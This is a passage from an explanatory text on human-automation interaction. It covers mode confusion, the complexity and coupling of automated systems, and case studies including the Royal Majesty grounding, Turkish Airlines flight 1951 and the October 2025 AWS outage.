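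The second officer's switch to manual steering shows that the crew had the authority to take over from the autopilot at any time during the previous 33 hours. In Bradshaw and colleagues' terms, the loose cable had reduced the navigation system's self-sufficiency but not its self-directedness, and the officers trusted it as much as before.

Neglect time gives a rough idea of how far its abilities had fallen. A drift of 17 miles in about 33 hours averages half a mile an hour. At that rate the ship would have been 200 metres off its track, the limit set in the autopilot, within about a quarter of an hour. An error of that size did no harm in mid-ocean. By the second evening it was far larger and the ship was close to shoals, so the officers needed to check the ship's position independently and often.

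The NTSB named the officers' overreliance on the automation as one part of the probable cause. It also blamed the design of the bridge system and its operating procedures, the cruise line's failure to train its officers adequately, and the second officer's failure to respond to the warning signs. The captain and the three other navigating officers were all on their first ship with an integrated bridge, and none had received classroom or simulator training on it. The autopilot's manufacturer had warned in its manual that a navigator might lose interest in overseeing a system that worked faultlessly, and had suggested automating the supervision as the next stage of development.

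Woods and Sarter call accidents that develop this way "going sour" accidents. A minor event creates a situation that the crew could in principle recover from, but a series of misjudgements and missed signals makes it serious. They warn that such cases look baffling afterwards, because a reviewer who knows where the ship was can easily pick out every clue. The officers received the same clues one at a time, over many hours, while a map showed the ship on course.

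### How often automation surprises pilots

The Royal Majesty is an extreme case, and accident reports cannot show how often surprises end harmlessly. In *Automation surprise*, De Boer and Hurts surveyed 200 Dutch airline pilots about ordinary flights. The survey asked pilots to describe the last time they had exclaimed something like "What is it doing now?", and 180 of them reported an event. De Boer and Dekker (2017) analysed the same survey further in *Models of Automation Surprise*.

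The researchers estimate that a pilot experiences about three surprises a year, or roughly one every hundred flights, since the pilots in the survey typically flew 28 flights a month. In 90% of the reported events, the aircraft did not enter an undesired state, such as the wrong altitude or speed. One event damaged the aircraft. From these figures, the researchers expect that about once every three years, each pilot will have a surprise serious enough to report.

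Most surprises are therefore harmless, but they are common enough for the exceptions to matter. A thousand pilots would have about 3,000 surprises a year, and if the survey is typical, around 300 of those surprises would put the aircraft in an undesired state. The survey is much less informative about accidents, because it includes only one case of damage, which is too few to establish a rate, and could not include pilots who had died in accidents.

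De Boer and Dekker also used the answers to compare two explanations of why surprises happen. The first is that operators trust the automation too much and stop looking for contrary information. The second is that people fit what they see into their current understanding of the situation until the mismatch becomes too large to ignore. Under the second explanation, lack of knowledge about the automation matters more than excessive trust. The researchers favour it, partly because 89% of the pilots who answered the question had noticed the surprise themselves, without an alarm or a colleague alerting them, and 59% said their trust in the automation had not changed.

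This evidence is weaker than it looks. The survey asked pilots about moments when they were surprised, so it could hardly pick up problems that nobody noticed. The officers of the Royal Majesty would have had no surprise to report until minutes before the grounding. Pilots gave a system malfunction as a cause in 63% of the events, and the researchers interpreted this as a lack of understanding because aircraft systems are so reliable. That interpretation may often be right, but the pilots themselves reported malfunctions. They mentioned too much trust or complacency in 38 of the 180 events (21%), so the survey does not rule that explanation out. The chief officer's mistake with the buoy on the Royal Majesty fits the second explanation well, but it also fits overreliance on the map display, which is how the NTSB described it.

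Most surprises are harmless, but they are also a poor guide to surprises that no crew has met before. *Automation Surprise in the 21st Century* (Dekker, 2019) discusses an accident for which the pilots had no appropriate training, written guidance or documentation, and were unlikely to have had any relevant experience. Pilots in such a case cannot use the workarounds that keep most surprises harmless, because nobody has yet had the chance to develop them.

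## Complexity and the operator's ability to predict

A modern autopilot can behave in more ways than anyone has time to teach, which is partly why crews are sometimes surprised by behavior that no crew has seen before. The number of possible behaviors depends on the autopilot's complexity, which is made up of its parts, modes and conditions.

How hard a machine is to predict depends more on its modes and the changes between them than on its number of parts. A machine with ten modes has 90 conceivable changes of mode, since each mode could lead to nine others. Designers permit only some of these changes and attach a trigger to each, such as a button press, an altitude or a sensor reading. If the next mode depends on six conditions that can each be true or false, there are 64 combinations. Many combinations lead to the same result, so the pilot need not learn 64 outcomes, but does need to know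 which conditions matter at the moment.

Olson counts the automated components and the calculations that produce their behaviour. In flight control software, most of these calculations are logical rather than numerical. According to Degani and Heymann, in *Pilot-Autopilot Interaction*, more than 80% of the code consists of logical statements, for example that pressing a certain button in cruise mode starts the descent if the pilot has already prepared a descent profile. (The sociologist Charles Perrow's "interactive complexity", in which failures combine in ways nobody planned, has more to do with coupling.)

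### Internal and operational complexity

A machine's internal complexity includes everything that determines its behaviour. Its operational complexity is the part the operator has to master to use it. A GPS receiver solves equations with signals from several satellites, but a ship's officer needs to know only the position and whether it still comes from the satellites. The receiver on the Royal Majesty was therefore operationally simple, but the ship's officers still did not notice when it stopped using satellite signals.

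Automation can also unintentionally make the operator's job more complex. In *Ecological Automation Design, Extending Work Domain Analysis*, Amelink (2010) explains that operators of automated processes still need to understand the underlying process, and increasingly need to understand how the automation works too. For example, a pilot who descends with the flight management system has to know not only how the aircraft responds to the controls, as in a manual descent, but also which altitude restriction governs, which mode uses it and what will end that mode.

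Woods and Sarter point out that such systems become complex without anyone deciding that they should. Manufacturers add features, modes and options one at a time, often to satisfy different customers, and the pilot has to manage them all. Airlines do not all use the same modes, but the unused ones remain in the software. Modes that do the same job have different names on different flight decks, so a pilot who changes aircraft has to relearn some of them.

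Woods subtitled his 1996 chapter on decomposing automation "Apparent Simplicity, Real Complexity". The mode control panel illustrates this contrast. It has a few knobs and buttons, and a pilot seems to need only to turn one knob and press one button to change altitude. The panel can be this small because each control serves several purposes and most of the conditions that determine which purpose applies are not shown on it. Designers can therefore simplify the panel without making the machine easier to predict.

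### One entry with two meanings

The Strasbourg crash shows how much can depend on a single condition, the active mode. In Olson's account, the crew meant to enter a three-degree angle, but the autopilot applied the entry as a descent rate of 3,300 feet per minute. At an approach speed of 140 knots, a three-degree path loses only about 740 feet per minute, so the aircraft would have descended more than four times as fast as the crew intended.

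Olson presents this mix-up as fact, but part of it is an inference. Flight data can show which mode was active and how fast the aircraft descended, but not what the pilots meant to do. A crew could also cause a steep descent by deliberately choosing the rate mode and dialling in the wrong number.

If the crew did confuse the modes, they could in principle have noticed the mistake in time, because the mode display shows which one is active. Some machines are harder to predict, because their behaviour depends on a condition the operator cannot look up.

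### Running the machine and the operator's model together

Asaf Degani, a researcher at NASA's Ames Research Center, and Michael Heymann, a computer scientist at the Technion in Israel, developed a method for finding such conditions during design. They start with a state-transition diagram, in which each state is one configuration of the machine and each arrow between states has a label for the event that triggers the change.

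They then draw a simpler diagram of the operator's model. Its states are the ones the display distinguishes, and its arrows are the changes an operator would expect after reading the manual. They also specify the operator's task, which is typically to know the machine's current mode and the mode that will follow any action.

Finally, they run the two diagrams together. Heymann and Degani describe this step formally in *On abstractions and simplifications in the design of human-automation interfaces*. Suppose the machine is in state q, the operator's model is in state p, and an event takes the machine to q′. If the operator can see the event and expects it to lead to p′, the pair (q, p) becomes (q′, p′). If the display does not reveal the event, the operator's model stays in p and the pair becomes (q′, p). The analyst follows every possible event from every pair the system can reach.

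The display or the manual is inadequate if the analyst reaches a pair in which the operator's model gives the wrong mode. It is also inadequate if the machine can make a visible change for which the operator's model has no arrow, or if one operator action could lead to either of two modes that the display does not distinguish.

Heymann and Degani illustrate the method with a vehicle gearbox that has eight internal states, but a smaller version with five is enough to show the problem. The driver pushes a lever up or down to change between low, medium and high gear. In low gear, the gearbox shifts automatically among three torque settings, Low 1, Low 2 and Low 3, according to load and speed. It starts in Low 1. Pushing the lever up selects medium gear from Low 1 or Low 2, but high gear from Low 3. The display shows only LOW, MEDIUM or HIGH, and the driver reasonably assumes that one push moves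 the gearbox by one gear.

| Actual state | Display | Lever up: driver expects | Lever up: result | Lever down: driver expects | Lever down: result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low 1 | LOW | medium | Medium | no change | no change |
| Low 2 | LOW | medium | Medium | no change | no change |
| Low 3 | LOW | medium | **High** | no change | no change |
| Medium | MEDIUM | high | High | low | Low 1 |
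| High | HIGH | no change | no change | medium | Medium |

The first pair is (Low 1, LOW). If the driver pushes the lever up at once, the pair becomes (Medium, MEDIUM), as expected. But suppose the driver accelerates first. The gearbox shifts to Low 2 and then to Low 3, and since the display still reads LOW, the driver's model stays at LOW. The pair is now (Low 3, LOW). When the driver pushes the lever up, the gearbox shifts to high, but the driver's model moves to medium. The display then reads HIGH, so the driver can discover the mistake, but only after the vehicle has changed gear.

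A better manual would not solve this. It could explain that a push up from LOW can lead to either medium or high gear, which would prevent wrong predictions. But the driver still could not predict which gear would follow without knowing the torque setting, or at least whether it is Low 3.

Heymann and Degani therefore consider a display that divides LOW in two. In the small version, LOW-1 would cover the first two torque settings and LOW-2 would cover the third. The driver could then predict the result of every push. This display still hides the difference between Low 1 and Low 2, but this does no harm because the lever has the same effect in both.

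The analysis treats each event as instantaneous. But a real driver might read LOW-1, and the gearbox might shift to Low 3 before the driver's hand reaches the lever. The display would contain enough information, but the driver would still get the wrong gear.

### An altitude that no display shows

Degani and Heymann found the same kind of flaw in the autopilot of an airliner in service. Rushby, a computer scientist who also analysed it, says the aircraft is one of the most widely used commercial types.

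Suppose the aircraft is climbing from 5,000 to 9,000 feet in vertical speed mode, which holds a chosen rate of climb. At 7,000 feet the autopilot switches itself to capture mode, which gradually reduces the climb to level off at 9,000. At 8,500 feet a controller tells the crew to go back down, and a pilot turns the altitude knob to the new altitude. If the new altitude is 8,000 feet, the aircraft descends and levels off there. If it is 6,000 feet, the aircraft keeps climbing at its current rate with no altitude at which it will stop, which pilots call "killing the capture".

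The outcome depends on the altitude at which capture mode began. The autopilot accepts a new altitude above 7,000 feet as a target but ignores a lower one. The mode display shows vertical speed mode in both cases, although the aircraft is heading for a target altitude in the first and climbing without limit in the second.

Pilots cannot learn the critical altitude in advance because it changes from climb to climb. Degani, Heymann and colleagues (2000), in *Some Formal Aspects of Human-Automation Interaction*, give the equation that triggers capture mode. For a climb, it amounts to:

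distance below the target = (rate of climb)² / (2 × acceleration used to level off)

If the autopilot levels off with a twentieth of the acceleration of gravity, it starts capture about 540 feet below the target when climbing at 2,500 feet per minute. At half that rate of climb, the distance falls to a quarter, about 135 feet. These distances are much shorter than the 2,000 feet in the example, but the problem is the same. To know the critical altitude, a pilot would have to watch for the automatic mode change and read the altimeter at that instant, because the cockpit displays do not retain that altitude.

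Degani and colleagues also compared the autopilot's behaviour with the manufacturer's training manuals. A careful reader of the manuals would conclude that during a climb, any new altitude setting below the aircraft cancels the capture. This is true of the 6,000-foot setting in the example but not the 8,000-foot one.

A pilot's report to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects crews' accounts of incidents, describes an aircraft that kept climbing after the first officer had set a lower altitude. The aircraft was climbing to 27,000 feet and had just passed 26,500 when a controller cleared it to descend to 24,000. The first officer set 24,000, but the autopilot was already in capture mode, so the aircraft continued to climb at about 300 feet per minute. No warning sounded, and neither pilot noticed until the controller asked for their altitude, which was 28,500 feet. At that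 rate, the climb from 27,000 feet would have taken about five minutes.

A pilot who applied the rule in the manuals would have predicted this climb, so the incident is weak evidence that the hidden altitude itself misled the crew. It better supports another point Degani and colleagues make, that many pilots do not know a new setting can cancel the capture.

Training could not fix the flaw, because even a pilot who knew the complete rule would not know the altitude needed to apply it. Degani and Heymann conclude that the manufacturer would have to change the display or the autopilot. They also write that after such an event, some pilots blame their own inattention, while others report a malfunction and ask a mechanic to repair the autopilot, which always passes its checks. This lends some support to de Boer and Dekker, who suspected that many of the malfunctions in their survey of Dutch pilots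 were really gaps in understanding.

### What the method can prove

Unlike simulator trials, a mathematical analysis can cover every combination of events in the diagrams, but its conclusions apply only to the diagrams. *Using Formal Verification to Evaluate Human-Automation Interaction*, a review of such methods by Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu, describes them as proving that an "appropriately scaled model" has or lacks certain properties. If the analyst has left out a condition that matters, the proof will not reveal the omission. Rushby, for instance, had to model more of the aircraft's motion than earlier studies of other autopilots had.

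The operator's diagram is a simplification too. It represents a pilot who has read the manual, remembers it and follows the display without a lapse. The method can therefore show that even this pilot would fail, but finding no conflict doesn't establish that a real pilot would succeed. Degani and colleagues give the example of another climb mode on the same aircraft, "change level", in which pilots can set any new altitude and the aircraft will go there. Once the autopilot has switched from change level to capture, though, a new setting puts it into vertical speed mode, where the aircraft may never level off. The manual describes this switch to vertical speed mode correctly, so the comparison reveals no conflict, but a pilot who has just set a new altitude safely may still not expect it.

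### What operators use their model for

Operators need a mental model of the machine for each part of supervising it. A pilot has to predict what the autopilot will do with an instruction, then compare the result with that prediction. If the first officer in the altitude incident expected the aircraft to start descending, a look at the altimeter some seconds later would have been enough to expose the problem.

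Intervention demands the most of the pilot's mental model, because the pilot has to reason backwards from odd behaviour to its cause. An aircraft that climbs when it should descend might have a faulty autopilot, an incorrect setting or a forgotten instruction in the flight management computer, and each calls for a different response. Olson notes that an inaccurate model can lead to errors at any of these stages.

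Pilots can also have the right knowledge and fail to use it, a problem human factors researchers call inert knowledge. Olson's example is a pilot who learned in training to program a holding pattern, the racetrack-shaped path that aircraft fly while they wait, but cannot recall the procedure when a controller asks for the pattern. The problem is most common with functions that pilots rarely use. A complex machine has many such functions, so adding topics to the training syllabus helps less than the extra hours would suggest.

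Airline training managers told Woods and Sarter that manufacturers were building systems that took more time to learn than the airlines had for training. Instructors taught a set of "basic" modes and left pilots to learn the others while flying passengers. The airlines did not agree on which modes were basic. Managers also said that they relied more than they liked on recipes, which are fixed sequences of steps that pilots can follow without understanding the machine.

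Recipes work well in the situations they were written for, but they are little help when the machine behaves oddly, because the pilot then needs to know why. Pilots also cannot stay entirely within the modes they know, since the software may enter another one by itself. Woods and Sarter add that when instructors find a better way to teach, commercial pressure leads airlines to shorten the course instead of teaching more in the same time.

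### What pilots know about their automation

Sarter and Woods began their research on the flight management system with a survey of airline pilots, published in 1992. Olson, citing the survey, reports that most of the pilots had been surprised by something the automation did, and that pilots often did not know how to correct its unwanted behaviour. He does not give the number of pilots or the percentages.

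Most pilots have been surprised at least once, but this is not strong evidence of poor understanding, because even a pilot with an excellent model of the machine could be surprised once in years of flying. The finding about corrections matters more because it concerns something pilots needed to know and did not. But this survey, like the Dutch one, could reveal only the gaps that pilots had already noticed.

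Simulator studies can also expose hidden gaps in operators' knowledge, because the researcher chooses the situation and knows how the automation will respond. Sarter and Woods followed their survey with a simulator experiment, published in 1994. In their 1998 review, they link the problems they saw in the simulator to both pilot training and the design of the automation. They also found that people who invest in automation often expect to spend less on expertise, but each new type of automation gives operators more to learn.

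Olson's doctoral research on automated clearances, completed in 1999, suggests that pilots do not fill these gaps steadily as they gain experience. The pilots least likely to notice the system's inappropriate behaviour had between 600 and 1,500 hours on their current type of aircraft. A pilot who flies 700 hours a year is in this range from late in the first year to early in the third.

Olson suggests that these pilots had forgotten some of their initial training and did not yet have enough experience to make up for it. Newer pilots would still remember the training, and more experienced pilots would have seen more of the system's odd behaviour. If he is right, airlines should schedule refresher training on rare modes at about the end of the first year, even though pilots may seem to need it least then.

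This explanation is tentative, and his 2000 report does not give the number of pilots in each group. His published experiment with Sarter on closely related questions had 30 pilots in all. If the doctoral study was a similar size, a few unusually observant or inattentive pilots could have produced the dip. Pilots in the middle group may also have trusted the system more, without knowing any less about it.

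### When designers can hide complexity safely

Heymann and Degani themselves object that a display showing everything that happens inside a machine would require enormous manuals and give operators more detail than they could cope with. Every display therefore leaves something out. A designer can reasonably argue that a pilot doesn't need to follow each step of the autopilot's logic, just as a driver doesn't need to follow each spark in the engine.

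This argument holds when the hidden differences do not affect anything the operator has to predict. The gearbox display can treat Low 1 and Low 2 as one setting because the lever has the same effect in both, as long as the label changes when the gearbox moves to Low 3. Degani and colleagues use "interface resolution" to mean the search for the least detailed display that still lets the operator predict what they need to. In one of their examples, a machine has three buttons, three safe states and one dangerous state that the operator must never enter. The display needs to distinguish only two groups of safe states, because the operator may press the same buttons in two of the three.

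The task determines which details of a machine can safely be hidden from its operator. Degani and Heymann describe a machine that always ends up in the same final state but can get there by two routes. An operator who cares only about the final state can ignore the condition that determines the route. But if one route passes through a state with a harmful side effect, such as deploying an aircraft's thrust reversers in flight, the operator must know the condition before pressing the button.

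A display can become inadequate without any change to the machine. A pilot needs to know the altitude at which capture begins if a controller changes the clearance in the last few hundred feet of a climb, but not if the aircraft levels off as planned. Designers who test only uninterrupted climbs would therefore have good reason to leave that altitude off the display.

Faults can have the same effect. On 25 February 2009, a Turkish Airlines Boeing 737-800 crashed during its approach to Amsterdam. In a passage that Amelink quotes, the Dutch Safety Board explains that the left radio altimeter, which measures height above the ground, had failed, and that the crew had no information about how it affected the autothrottle. Pilots can fly safely without knowing about that connection while the altimeter works, but after it failed, the only sign that the autothrottle was in the wrong mode was the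 word "RETARD" on the main displays. The Board concluded that the crew could not have understood the indications with the knowledge they had.

Designers can therefore be confident in hiding a detail only if they have considered the operator's tasks when plans change and parts fail, as well as in normal operation. Woods and Sarter argue that better feedback, particularly about what the machine will do next, can offset some of the remaining complexity. They also want manufacturers to remove modes that pilots do not need and simplify the automatic changes between the others, which would leave less to hide.

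## Coupling and effects that spread

The crew of the Turkish Airlines 737 did not know that a faulty radio altimeter could affect the autothrottle. This link is an example of coupling, a term researchers use in two ways.

In human factors, coupling usually means interconnection between components. Olson takes this sense from Woods and colleagues and illustrates it with a diagram linking the flight management computer to fourteen other items, including the autopilot, fuel system, clock and navigation database. In a highly interconnected system, an entry or a fault can affect many components.

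In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow focuses more on slack. He calls a process tightly coupled if it cannot be delayed, its steps must happen in a fixed order, and there is only one way to reach the goal. The only substitutes are those that designers provided in advance. In a loosely coupled process, people can pause, change the order or improvise.

A system can be coupled in how far effects spread but hardly at all in how soon they do, or the reverse. Suppose a supermarket's computer uses each sale to update the stock count, the next order, the delivery schedule and the accounts. One wrong barcode affects all of them, but the shop holds several days' stock and a clerk can correct the order before it goes out. A simple airbag system has a crash sensor, a controller and an inflator, with few links to anything else, but it works in a fraction of a second, so nobody can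 step in. The definition of coupling given earlier covers both senses because operators need to know how far an effect will spread and how soon.

Coupling is also different from complexity. The airbag has few parts but is tightly coupled. A national postal service has thousands of machines, vans and offices, but if one sorting office breaks down, the mail can wait or go through another. The gearbox in the earlier example was hard to predict even though it had no links to other systems.

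### Perrow's grid

Perrow considered both coupling and how parts interact. In linear interactions, parts affect one another in an expected and visible sequence. In complex interactions, they also affect one another outside that sequence, for instance because two of them share a power supply. A machine with many modes may still have mostly linear interactions.

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
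|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dams. Central control works best. | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, aircraft. They need central and local control at once. |
| **Loose coupling** | Most manufacturing, the post office. Either kind of control works. | Universities, research firms. Local control works best. |

Tight coupling calls for central control because people have no time to debate and must carry out a prepared response immediately. Complex interactions call for local control because failures can combine in ways that nobody foresaw or prepared for, so the people closest to the trouble have to investigate and improvise. Perrow argues that an organisation cannot do well at both central and local control, and that serious accidents in systems with both properties are therefore inevitable, or "normal", even if they are rare.

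Perrow also holds that some accidents come from interactions between parts rather than the failure of any one part. *Perrow's 'System Accidents'*, a commentary that applies his ideas to aviation, points out that the interface between two parts can count as a part. On that view, engineers can look for faults in interfaces as they do in other parts.

Researchers on high-reliability organisations, notably Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin at the University of California, Berkeley, disputed Perrow's claim that central and local control are incompatible. They studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and electricity grids, which had fewer accidents than his theory seemed to predict. On a carrier, officers give orders through a strict hierarchy in routine operations, but when there is trouble, decisions pass to whoever knows most about it. Even a junior sailor who sees a hazard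 on the flight deck can stop a landing. Constant training gives people at every level the same goals and procedures, so they can act independently without working against one another.

These cases show that an organisation can switch between the two kinds of control, but they are weaker evidence that it can do so in the most dangerous part of Perrow's grid. Air traffic controllers keep aircraft miles apart, which gives them some slack, and a carrier can often delay a landing. The researchers also chose organisations with good safety records, so their studies don't show how many others had the same habits and still had accidents. Perrow's theory is also hard to test, because it gives no rate at which "inevitable" accidents should occur.

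### Watching the right place

Operators of a highly interconnected system have to consider how an action will affect parts they don't mean to change. Suppose a crew has programmed an arrival for the left runway of a parallel pair. The controller has told them to cross a waypoint at or above 6,000 feet, and a pilot has typed this restriction into the flight management computer. The controller then moves them to the right runway. When the pilot selects the new runway, the computer replaces the stored arrival and deletes the altitude restriction, although the controller still expects the crew to obey it.

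The pilot checks the runway and the new track on the map, and both are correct. The altitudes are on another page, which the pilot has no particular reason to open. Minutes later, the aircraft descends through 6,000 feet before it reaches the waypoint. This reverses the problem in the earlier descent example, because the crew remember a restriction that the computer no longer has.

This link is not tight in Perrow's sense, because the crew have several minutes to re-enter the restriction. But that time helps only if they notice the deletion. Olson points out that coupling often produces extra effects like this, and that pilots who check mainly for expected events tend to miss them.

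Olson describes a similar link in the crash of a Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia, in December 1995. The crew had accepted an unexpected change of approach and were short of time. When they changed a waypoint, the automation removed some navigation information from their displays. He lists this among the reasons they were unsure of their position and did not realise how close they were to steeply rising ground.

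Faults spread along the same links, so operators may first see the symptoms far from the source. After finding the source, they still have to work out what else it affects.

### Turkish Airlines flight 1951

Flight 1951 was carrying 135 people, nine of whom died in the crash. The Dutch Safety Board's *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol airport, 25 February 2009* (2010) traces how the altimeter affected the engines.

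The aircraft had two radio altimeters, which measure height by timing a radio signal's trip to the ground and back. During the approach, the left one read −8 feet. Investigators never found the cause. The altimeter's computer classified the reading as valid, so no fault warning appeared.

The autothrottle took its height from the left altimeter and would switch to the right one only if the left reading was marked unusable. The Dutch Safety Board calls this a relic of the original 737 design, which gave priority to the captain's side. The right-hand autopilot was in use, and it was receiving the correct height from the right altimeter.

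In the last moments of an automatic landing, the autothrottle enters a mode called "retard flare" and reduces the engines to idle. The mode requires a height of less than 27 feet, flaps extended beyond 12.5 degrees, an autothrottle that is controlling speed, and an aircraft that is not holding or flying to a selected altitude. As the aircraft approached the runway at 2,000 feet, the false height reading and the flap setting met their conditions, but the autopilot was still holding altitude. The crew then selected vertical speed mode to descend, which met the last condition, and the thrust levers moved to idle.

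The crew expected this at that moment. Air traffic control had lined them up only 5.5 nautical miles from the runway, which put them above the glide path, the ideal descent path for landing. They had to lose height and speed together, which requires very little thrust, so for about 75 seconds the aircraft did what they wanted.

After that, the autothrottle should have added thrust. It did not, and the autopilot kept raising the nose to stay on the glide path as the aircraft slowed. At about 750 feet, the speed fell below the selected 144 knots while the pilots were going through the landing checklist. They did not react until 24 seconds later, when, at about 460 feet, the control columns shook to warn of an approaching stall.

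The first officer pushed the thrust levers forward, but the captain took over the controls, and the autothrottle immediately pulled the levers back to idle. By the time the pilots selected full thrust, nine seconds after the stall warning began, the aircraft had stalled and was too low to recover.

The Dutch Safety Board attributed other symptoms to the altimeter fault. The landing gear warning sounded several times during the descent. The left autopilot would not engage because it had stored the false height. The bars that show a pilot how to steer disappeared from the captain's display, and a light warned against arming the speed brakes, the panels on the wings that help slow the aircraft after landing. According to the Board, these symptoms did not indicate that the autothrottle was in the wrong mode.

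The crew seem to have identified the source of some of the trouble. The captain said "radio altimeter" after the first gear warning, and another pilot, who was on board as an observer, later remarked on the altimeter failure. But they could not infer that the failure would affect the autothrottle, because their manuals and training did not cover the link between the two.

Dekker (2009), in *Report of the Flight Crew Human Factors Investigation*, a study for the Dutch Safety Board, mainly argues that the manuals would have led the pilots to believe that the right autopilot protected the flight from the left altimeter. He also suggests that they may have chosen it for that reason, though his main point does not depend on this. The suggestion is doubtful, because the airline normally used the right autopilot when the first officer was flying, and the crew had used it since departure.

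Dekker and the Dutch Safety Board put different weight on the crew's part in the accident. The Board includes the failure to monitor airspeed among the causes, and says the captain should have abandoned the landing at 1,000 feet because the crew had not finished preparing for it. Dekker stresses how hard it is to notice that something has failed to happen, in this case that the speed had not stopped falling and the mode had not changed. He objects to advice that crews should watch the automation more closely, because a single altimeter fault could still cause another accident. Both can be right, since a go-around at 1,000 feet would probably have saved this flight but would have left the link in place on later flights.

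Other crews had landed safely after a false height triggered retard flare. This happened on two of this aircraft's flights in the two days before the accident, and both crews disconnected the autothrottle. Boeing had reviewed two similar events in 2004, at 2,100 and 1,200 feet, and decided that they were not a safety problem, partly because pilots had enough warnings to intervene. On flight 1951 the mode also came on at about 2,000 feet, but approaching the glide slope from above used up most of the slack before the crew could see anything wrong.

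### The AWS outage of 20 October 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out computing over the internet. In October 2025, a fault in one of its automated systems disrupted many services in its Northern Virginia region for more than 14 hours. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) explains how the fault spread. All times here are Pacific time.

The fault began in the automation that maintains the network addresses of DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services depend on. Programs find DynamoDB by looking up its name in the Domain Name System, the internet's address directory. A program called the Planner monitors the equipment that receives DynamoDB's traffic and regularly makes a new plan of which addresses the directory should list. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, run independently in separate groups of data centres and write these plans to the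 directory.

Shortly before midnight on 19 October, one Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the last one applied, but then ran into unusual delays. Meanwhile, a second Enactor applied a much newer plan and began deleting old ones. The first Enactor, whose check was now out of date, overwrote the new plan with its old one. The second Enactor then deleted the old plan, even though it was now in use. The deletion emptied the directory entry for DynamoDB at 11:48 pm and left the system in a state that no Enactor could repair.

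Engineers identified the problem within an hour and restored the addresses by 2:25 am. The outage continued for almost 12 more hours as its effects spread from one service to the next:

- **New servers.** EC2, the service that rents out virtual servers, has a manager program that keeps a lease on each physical machine. The program must renew these leases regularly, and it needs DynamoDB to do so. During the database failure many leases expired, which made the machines unavailable for new virtual servers. When DynamoDB returned, the program had so many leases to renew that they timed out before it could finish, and the failed attempts added to the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this. Engineers limited incoming work and restarted parts of the program, which restored the leases by 5:28 am.
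- **Network settings.** EC2 could now launch virtual servers, but a backlog delayed the settings that they needed to communicate. The delays lasted until 10:36 am.
- **Load balancers.** These systems spread traffic across many servers and remove any that fail a health check. Some new servers failed only because their network settings had not arrived. The load balancers repeatedly removed and restored healthy equipment, which overloaded the checking system and caused the automation to take still more capacity out of service. At 9:36 am engineers turned off this automatic response.
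- **Lambda.** This service runs customers' programs on demand. The failed health checks shut down some of its servers, and the trouble with EC2 made it hard to replace them.

The effects also reached people who had never heard of DynamoDB. heise online's *AWS Outage* (2025) reports that the messaging service Signal was down for hours.

The outage continued after the original fault was repaired and the database was back, because each service had its own backlog or false alarm. Engineers dealt with these in turn, largely by loosening the coupling, for example by slowing requests and stopping the automatic removal of servers. The damage was smaller where the coupling was already loose. Virtual servers that were running before the outage kept running because they did not need a new lease.

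The engineers also had hours to improvise, whereas the Turkish Airlines crew had seconds. But AWS's automation had emptied the directory entry before anyone could intervene, so the amount of slack varied greatly between parts of the same system.

### What redundancy cures

The outage led to discussion among AWS's customers about redundancy and the use of several regions, as InfoQ (2025) reports. Redundancy means having more than one part that can do the same job. It works very well against independent failures. Suppose each of three parts has a probability *p* of failing during some period, and all three also depend on a shared link that fails with probability *c*. The probability of losing all three is then:

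*c* + (1 − *c*) × *p*³

If each part's chance of failure, *p*, is 1 in 100 and the parts share no link, the chance of losing all three is 1 in a million. A shared link that fails 1 time in 1,000 raises that chance to about 1 in 1,000. Adding a fourth part would reduce the risk by almost nothing, because the link accounts for nearly all of it.

The three Enactors could cope with the loss of a data centre, but they all worked on the same directory entry and relied on the same stored plans. The fault required at least two Enactors, because one had to delete the plan that another had just applied. This fits Perrow's warning that safeguards add complexity and may create new kinds of accident. A single Enactor would have left AWS exposed to more ordinary failures, so it would not necessarily have been better.

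A backup can also fail to help because nothing triggers the switch to it. This happened in two systems whose designers had prepared for missing data but not for wrong data. The 737 had a working right altimeter, but the autothrottle would use it only if the left altimeter's reading was marked as unusable. AWS's customer support site was designed to bypass an account-checking system if that system failed to respond. During the outage, the system responded with invalid data instead, and the site locked out legitimate users.

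Comparing two sources can catch some errors. From 2006, Boeing equipped new aircraft with autothrottle software that allowed retard flare only if the two altimeters agreed to within 20 feet. About 1,200 older aircraft, including the one that crashed, could not use this software, and the Dutch Safety Board's tests showed that it did not always prevent the unwanted mode. A comparison is also useful only if the sources are independent. On the Royal Majesty, the autopilot compared two positions that agreed because both came from the same compass and speed readings.

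Using several regions has the same limitation. During the AWS outage, customers who kept copies of their DynamoDB tables in other regions could still use those copies. But for about an hour and a half, some customers of Redshift, an AWS service for analysing data, could not run queries in any region. A defect made Redshift check their identities through Northern Virginia, whichever region they were using.

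Some of the changes AWS planned after the outage add slack instead of more copies. One limits how much capacity a load balancer can remove when health checks fail, and another slows incoming work when a queue grows too long. These changes give operators more time to find a hidden link after something has gone wrong, without requiring engineers to find every such link in advance.

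## How the four properties differ and combine in real systems

If two of the properties always occurred together, they would not need separate names. In the earlier examples, a depth alarm has autonomy without authority, and the A320's bank limit has authority with very little autonomy. An airbag is tightly coupled but simple, while the gearbox was hard to predict even though it had no links to anything else. These examples separate two of the six possible pairs of properties, leaving four to consider.

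### Four properties or fewer

Authority does not require complexity. On some railways, a mechanical arm beside the track applies the brakes of any train that passes a red signal. The driver cannot prevent this, yet the arm has only two positions. By contrast, the flight-planning aid that pilots tested made elaborate calculations but could not move any of the controls.

Authority and coupling can also exist separately. A hotel safe that rejects every code for fifteen minutes after several wrong ones overrules the guest but affects nothing else. A weather service that sends one forecast to hundreds of airlines has no authority over them, but a mistake in the forecast can disrupt all their plans at once.

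Autonomy is just as easy to separate from complexity and coupling. A thermostat is autonomous but simple, running all winter on one rule, whereas a complex camera with dozens of modes takes a picture only when someone presses the button. A solar garden lamp is autonomous but not coupled to its neighbours, so it can switch itself on every evening for years without affecting them. An emergency shutdown in a chemical plant is tightly coupled, stopping pumps, valves and heaters within seconds, but it may need an operator's command to begin.

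These cases show that the properties can vary independently, but not that an operator gains anything by distinguishing all four. Billings listed complexity, coupling, autonomy and opacity, and left out authority. But his list does not capture how the bank limits on the A320 and the Boeing 777 differ. A pilot with a good reason to bank more steeply can do so only in the Boeing, although both limits act without a request, for a short time, and on much the same measurements.

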